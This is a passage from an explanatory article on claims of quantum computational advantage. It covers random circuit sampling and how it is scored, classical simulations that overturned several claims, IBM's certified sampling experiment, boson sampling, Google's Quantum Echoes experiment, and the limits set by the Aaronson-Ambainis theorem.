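Most of these experiments use random circuit sampling. The experimenters program the device to apply a random sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits. The n qubits all start as 0, and measuring them at the end gives a string of n bits. Interference makes some strings more likely than others. The task is to produce strings with approximately the right probabilities.

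Experimenters score the output of an n-qubit device by calculating the ideal probability of each string the device produced, averaging these probabilities, multiplying by 2ⁿ and subtracting 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give the four possible strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. A perfect device produces the likely strings more often, so the average is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.345, and the score is 4 × 0.345 − 1 = 0.38. Random guessing gives an average of 0.25 and a score of 0. For large random circuits, a perfect device scores about 1.

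Real devices score much lower because their gates make errors. If the errors are rare enough, the score is close to the fidelity, which measures how well the state in the device matches the intended one. A fidelity of 0.002 roughly means that one run in 500 is free of errors. Telling such a device apart from random guessing takes at least about 250,000 samples (1/0.002²).

The score matters most for circuits that no classical computer can simulate, but it can't be computed directly for them because their ideal probabilities are unknown. Experimenters therefore estimate it indirectly. They remove some gates so that the circuit splits into parts small enough to simulate, or they run a circuit forward and then backward and count how often the device returns to its starting string. Hangleiter considers this ordinary experimental physics, since several independent estimates agree. But it requires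 trust in the experimenters' description of the device.

### Why researchers believe the task is hard

Nobody has proved that classical computers can't sample from random circuits quickly. The argument that they can't starts from the fact that computing an exact output probability is as hard as the counting problems behind P^#P. As Aaronson explains, a fast classical method for perfect sampling would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. For approximate sampling, the argument also needs the conjecture that typical random circuits are about as hard as the worst ones.

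Even this extended argument applies only to nearly perfect samples, but many of the experiments have fidelities around 0.1 percent. Hangleiter says this is probably the strongest objection to the claims. He answers that years of work have produced no efficient classical algorithm for matching such fidelities, and that the hardness of factoring is supported by the same kind of evidence.

A classical program might also get a good score without imitating the device. Aaronson and Gunn (2020), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, showed that this is hard if no fast classical algorithm can estimate the probability of a given string even slightly better than by always answering 2⁻ⁿ. Later programs scored above zero by deleting the gates between two groups of qubits and sampling each group separately. According to Hangleiter's figures, each additional layer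 of gates lowers the score of the best such programs by 33 to 39 percent on circuits like Google's, compared with 18 to 33 percent for the experiments. The experiments are ahead, but a better program could match them.

Noise also limits the claim, because a polynomial-time classical algorithm can imitate the noisy device if the error rate per gate stays constant while circuits grow. The advantage therefore lasts at larger sizes only if error rates keep falling.

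### Google's 2019 run and its simulations

In 2019 Google ran random circuits of 20 layers on 53 qubits of its Sycamore chip. It collected a million samples in about 200 seconds, with a linear cross-entropy score of about 0.002, and estimated that the Summit supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task.

That estimate assumed a particular classical algorithm. As Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, other researchers soon estimated that the task would take two and a half days on a supercomputer. Simulations then took days on a small cluster of graphics processors, then hours, then minutes. Eventually a classical computer produced better samples than Google's experiment had, in less time.

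Most of these simulations use tensor networks. Each gate becomes a small table of numbers, and two tables share an index where one gate acts on the output of another. To find an output probability, the program merges the tables one pair at a time until a single number is left. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest table produced during merging, so a better merging order can greatly reduce it. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of these methods, describes a "big-head" algorithm that divides the network into two parts and chooses which qubits to leave open according to the merging order. Programs can also reuse much of the computation for many output strings.

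Comparisons between these simulations need care because they don't all perform the same task. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) contrasts three studies. In one, the researchers merged the network once, and all the samples shared that computation. In another, the researchers used secondary storage, such as disks, and aimed to calculate every amplitude. The third, a 304-second simulation on 41.9 million processor cores of China's Sunway supercomputer, had a different goal from the other two.

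The simulations refuted Google's claim about classical computing time but supported its account of the device. Researchers have since computed the true score of the 2019 run, and it matches Google's original estimate within the error bars.

### The newest circuit-sampling runs

*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on 61 qubits of IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip, accessed through IBM's customer cloud service. The chip produced a million samples from a 36-layer circuit in 19 seconds.

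They estimate that computing one output probability classically takes about 7 × 10²¹ multiplications of complex numbers, each of which takes 8 basic operations. The classical method needs about ten probabilities per sample, but matching the device's fidelity of 0.23 percent takes only 0.23 percent of that work. A million samples would therefore take 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 110 years on the Frontier supercomputer running at a fifth of its theoretical speed.

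They apply the same method to the main earlier experiments, again for a million samples:

| Device | Year of publication | Qubits | Layers | Fidelity | Estimated time on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Sycamore | 2019 | 53 | 20 | 0.2% | 14 days |
| USTC Zuchongzhi | 2021 | 56 | 20 | 0.06% | 45 days |
| Google Sycamore, improved | 2024 | 67 | 32 | 0.1% | 1,500 years |
| USTC Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 2025 | 83 | 32 | 0.025% | 210 million years |
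| Quantinuum H2 | 2025 | 56 | 20 | 17% | 70 years |
| Quantinuum Helios | 2026 | 98 | 26 | 4.5% | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | 2026 | 61 | 36 | 0.23% | 110 years |

USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China. The Quantinuum devices use trapped ions, and any two of their qubits can interact directly. The others use superconducting circuits in which only neighbouring qubits interact.

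These times are neither lower bounds nor the best classical results. They assume unlimited memory, which favours the classical computer, but also a separate calculation for each probability, which wastes work. For the first row, a method that reuses its calculations would take six seconds on Frontier instead of 14 days, making it about 200,000 times faster. Nobody has shown that the deeper circuits allow such a large improvement. If they did, the Nighthawk run would take about five hours, but the Helios run would still take more than a billion years. The case for Helios therefore has a much larger margin against better classical algorithms.

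According to Hangleiter, the 2019 run is the only one of these circuit-sampling experiments that anyone has simulated, although the 2021 run seems feasible to simulate. He concludes that quantum advantage exists. When he informally asked other researchers, fewer than half agreed, often because they knew about the simulations of the 2019 run but not about the later experiments.

### An experiment with a certificate

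On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a different kind of sampling experiment, designed to make the fidelity easier to verify. The circuit consists mostly of Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate quickly. Extra qubits check for errors during the run, and the experimenters discard every run in which a check detects one. They can measure the fidelity of the Clifford circuit directly. To make the circuit hard to simulate, they then add non-Clifford T gates, but only where these don't affect the checks. The checks therefore detect the same errors as before, and most of the measured fidelity carries over to the full circuit.

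IBM declared that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The first version of its doped Clifford sampling experiment had 70 qubits in a row and 468 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs. They merged the tensor network from one end of the row to the other instead of following the circuit through time. The largest table has one index for every second layer of gates, so 70 layers give 35 indices, however many T gates there are. The calculated probabilities were consistent with IBM's fidelity estimate.

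The experimenters responded by joining the ends of the row to form a ring. Any stretch of qubits on a ring has two ends, so the same method needs about twice as many indices, which makes it far from feasible. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe the new version, which used 64 qubits and 314 T gates, in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. It produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes with a fidelity of at least 0.349, at 95 percent confidence. They judged the sampling task infeasible for existing classical methods but expected better methods to reduce the classical computing time.

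In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples in 14.4 minutes on eight GPUs, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. Their program picks the first 44 bits of each string at random, since their correct distribution is almost uniform. It then calculates the amplitudes of all 2²⁰ possible endings and draws one with the right probability. They also took 21 minutes to simulate an earlier 70-qubit experiment that had no T gates inside the circuit. The experimenters' estimates for simulating it classically had ranged up to 10²⁵ seconds.

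The verification method made the ring circuit easier to simulate. Good checks leave few places for T gates, especially early in the circuit, and only one of the 314 T gates is in the first 50 of the 73 layers. Late T gates add little to the difficulty of classical simulation. Qiu and colleagues found that this conflict between checking and hardness of simulation isn't universal, so a different design might avoid it.

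### Photons and echoes

Boson sampling, which Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed in 2011, uses photons instead of qubits. The photons pass through a random network of beamsplitters, and detectors record where they come out. The amplitude of each outcome is given by the permanent of a matrix, which is extremely hard to compute in general. Experiments mostly use a variant called Gaussian boson sampling. The computation needed to simulate it exactly on a classical computer depends mainly on how many photons the detectors register.

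USTC ran a boson sampling experiment in 2020, and the company Xanadu ran another in 2022. Hangleiter reports that classical computers have reproduced every boson sampling experiment except one from 2025, in which USTC detected up to 3,050 photons. He finds the evidence from boson sampling weaker than the evidence from random circuits, partly because researchers have not agreed on a single score for boson sampling.

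Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, published in October 2025, measures a number instead of producing samples. A 65-qubit random circuit runs forward, a small operation disturbs one qubit, and the circuit runs backward. Without the disturbance, the backward run would restore the initial state. The experiment repeats this sequence once, so that the different ways the disturbance can spread interfere with each other, and then measures the average value of one qubit. Google's Willow chip took 2.1 hours for a measurement that Google estimated would take the Frontier supercomputer 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

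A second quantum computer can repeat this measurement and should get the same number, within the margin of error, whereas two correct runs of a sampling experiment almost never produce the same strings. But agreement between quantum computers doesn't show that the number is hard to calculate classically, and a better classical algorithm could still refute the claim of an advantage.

### Simulating physics and chemistry

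Physicists often want to know the quantum behaviour of a material or molecule. For a row of 100 magnetic atoms that interact only with their neighbours, the input can be a list of 99 interactions. A quantum computer represents each atom by a qubit and repeatedly applies each interaction for a short time. The result approaches the true behaviour as the time steps get shorter. A classical computer that stores the full quantum state needs 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) amplitudes.

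An exponentially large quantum state doesn't by itself prove a quantum advantage, because there are often classical shortcuts. In 2023 IBM simulated a system of magnetic particles on 127 qubits, and the standard classical methods it used for comparison failed where the entanglement was strong. Other researchers soon reproduced the measured values with better classical methods.

A classical method that could quickly simulate every quantum system could also simulate every quantum computer, including one running Shor's algorithm. Aaronson considers physics and chemistry the best prospect known for making quantum computers economically useful. Hangleiter writes that existing devices are nowhere near a useful advantage in either field.

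### Why the theorem doesn't apply

The random circuit in a sampling experiment resembles the inputs in the simulation theorem, but its description is short and the classical computer has all of it. In the Nighthawk run, three angles describe each of the 2,196 random one-qubit gates, and the pattern of the two-qubit gates is fixed. At 32 bits per angle, the description takes up about 26 kilobytes, which a classical computer can read in a fraction of a second. Calculating a single output probability from it would take Frontier hours even at full speed, and the full sampling task would take about a century.

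The simulation theorem limits only the number of reads, so it can't reduce this time, even if the experimenters ask only whether the first output bit is 1. Quantum Echoes is a real example, because its result is the average of a one-bit measurement.

The theorem rules out an exponential saving only if the algorithm has to read its input as a black box, the input is uniformly random and the output is a single bit:

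| Claimed advantage | Is the input a black box? | Is it uniformly random? | Is the output one bit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | no, the computer has the whole number | no, Shor's algorithm queries a periodic list | no, though one can ask for one bit of a factor |
| Simulating chemistry | no, a list of interactions describes the molecule | no | usually a number, such as an energy |
| Random circuit sampling | no, a list of gates describes the circuit | yes, apart from the fixed gate pattern | no, a long string |
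| Quantum Echoes | no, a list of gates describes the circuit | yes, apart from the fixed gate pattern | yes, averaged over many runs |
| Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem | yes | yes | no, a codeword |
| Yes-or-no questions about random strings | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last row meets all three conditions. The first four claims concern computing time, and a sufficiently fast classical algorithm could overturn any of them. Qiu and colleagues overturned the claim for IBM's experiment with such an algorithm, without using anything from the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. In its black-box form, the search problem has a proven lower bound on classical reads, so no classical algorithm can remove the advantage.

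### Qubits, gates and error correction

The theorem compares classical algorithms with an ideal quantum computer that has perfect gates, unlimited memory and unlimited computation between queries, so better hardware can't overcome the limit. The theorem doesn't describe how well real devices work, and it doesn't make them harder to build.

Engineers can also improve a quantum computer without knowing which algorithm it will run. Factoring, chemistry simulation and random circuits all break down into gates on one or two qubits, so lower error rates help all of them. Google's 2019 chip had an error rate of about 0.6 percent per two-qubit gate, and Quantinuum's 56-qubit device reached 0.15 percent. At the lower rate, an error still occurs about once every 670 two-qubit gates, while breaking widely used encryption would take billions of gates.

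Long computations therefore need error correction, which stores each logical qubit in many physical ones and repeatedly checks for and corrects errors. These steps are the same whether the logical qubits hold a random string, a periodic list or a model of a molecule. Hangleiter expects the next generation of machines to have about 100 logical qubits, built from 1,000 to 10,000 physical ones, and to run up to a million gates. Breaking encryption would require thousands of logical qubits.

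IBM's sampling experiment only detected errors, which takes fewer resources than correcting them. The checks raised the fidelity of the Clifford circuit 131-fold, but discarding the faulty runs reduced the rate of usable samples 990-fold. In larger circuits, almost every run would contain an error, so this method can't replace error correction. This limit comes from noise, so it would be the same even if the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture were false.

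### Where to look for new algorithms

Swayne expects algorithm research to shift towards problems with helpful mathematical or physical structure because of the theorem. Most researchers were already looking there, but they no longer need to search for an exponential reduction in the number of reads needed to answer yes-or-no questions about random data. Polynomial reductions remain possible, as in the block-search example. But Aaronson warned in 2022 that error correction slows quantum computers so much that a quadratic speedup may not produce a net gain for a very long time, if ever.

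Structure doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Several quantum algorithms for machine learning seemed exponentially faster than classical ones until 2018, when Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for recommendation systems that was only polynomially slower than the quantum one. Other researchers extended Tang's approach to more of these problems. Aaronson therefore thinks the field needs new problems to solve at least as much as new quantum techniques.
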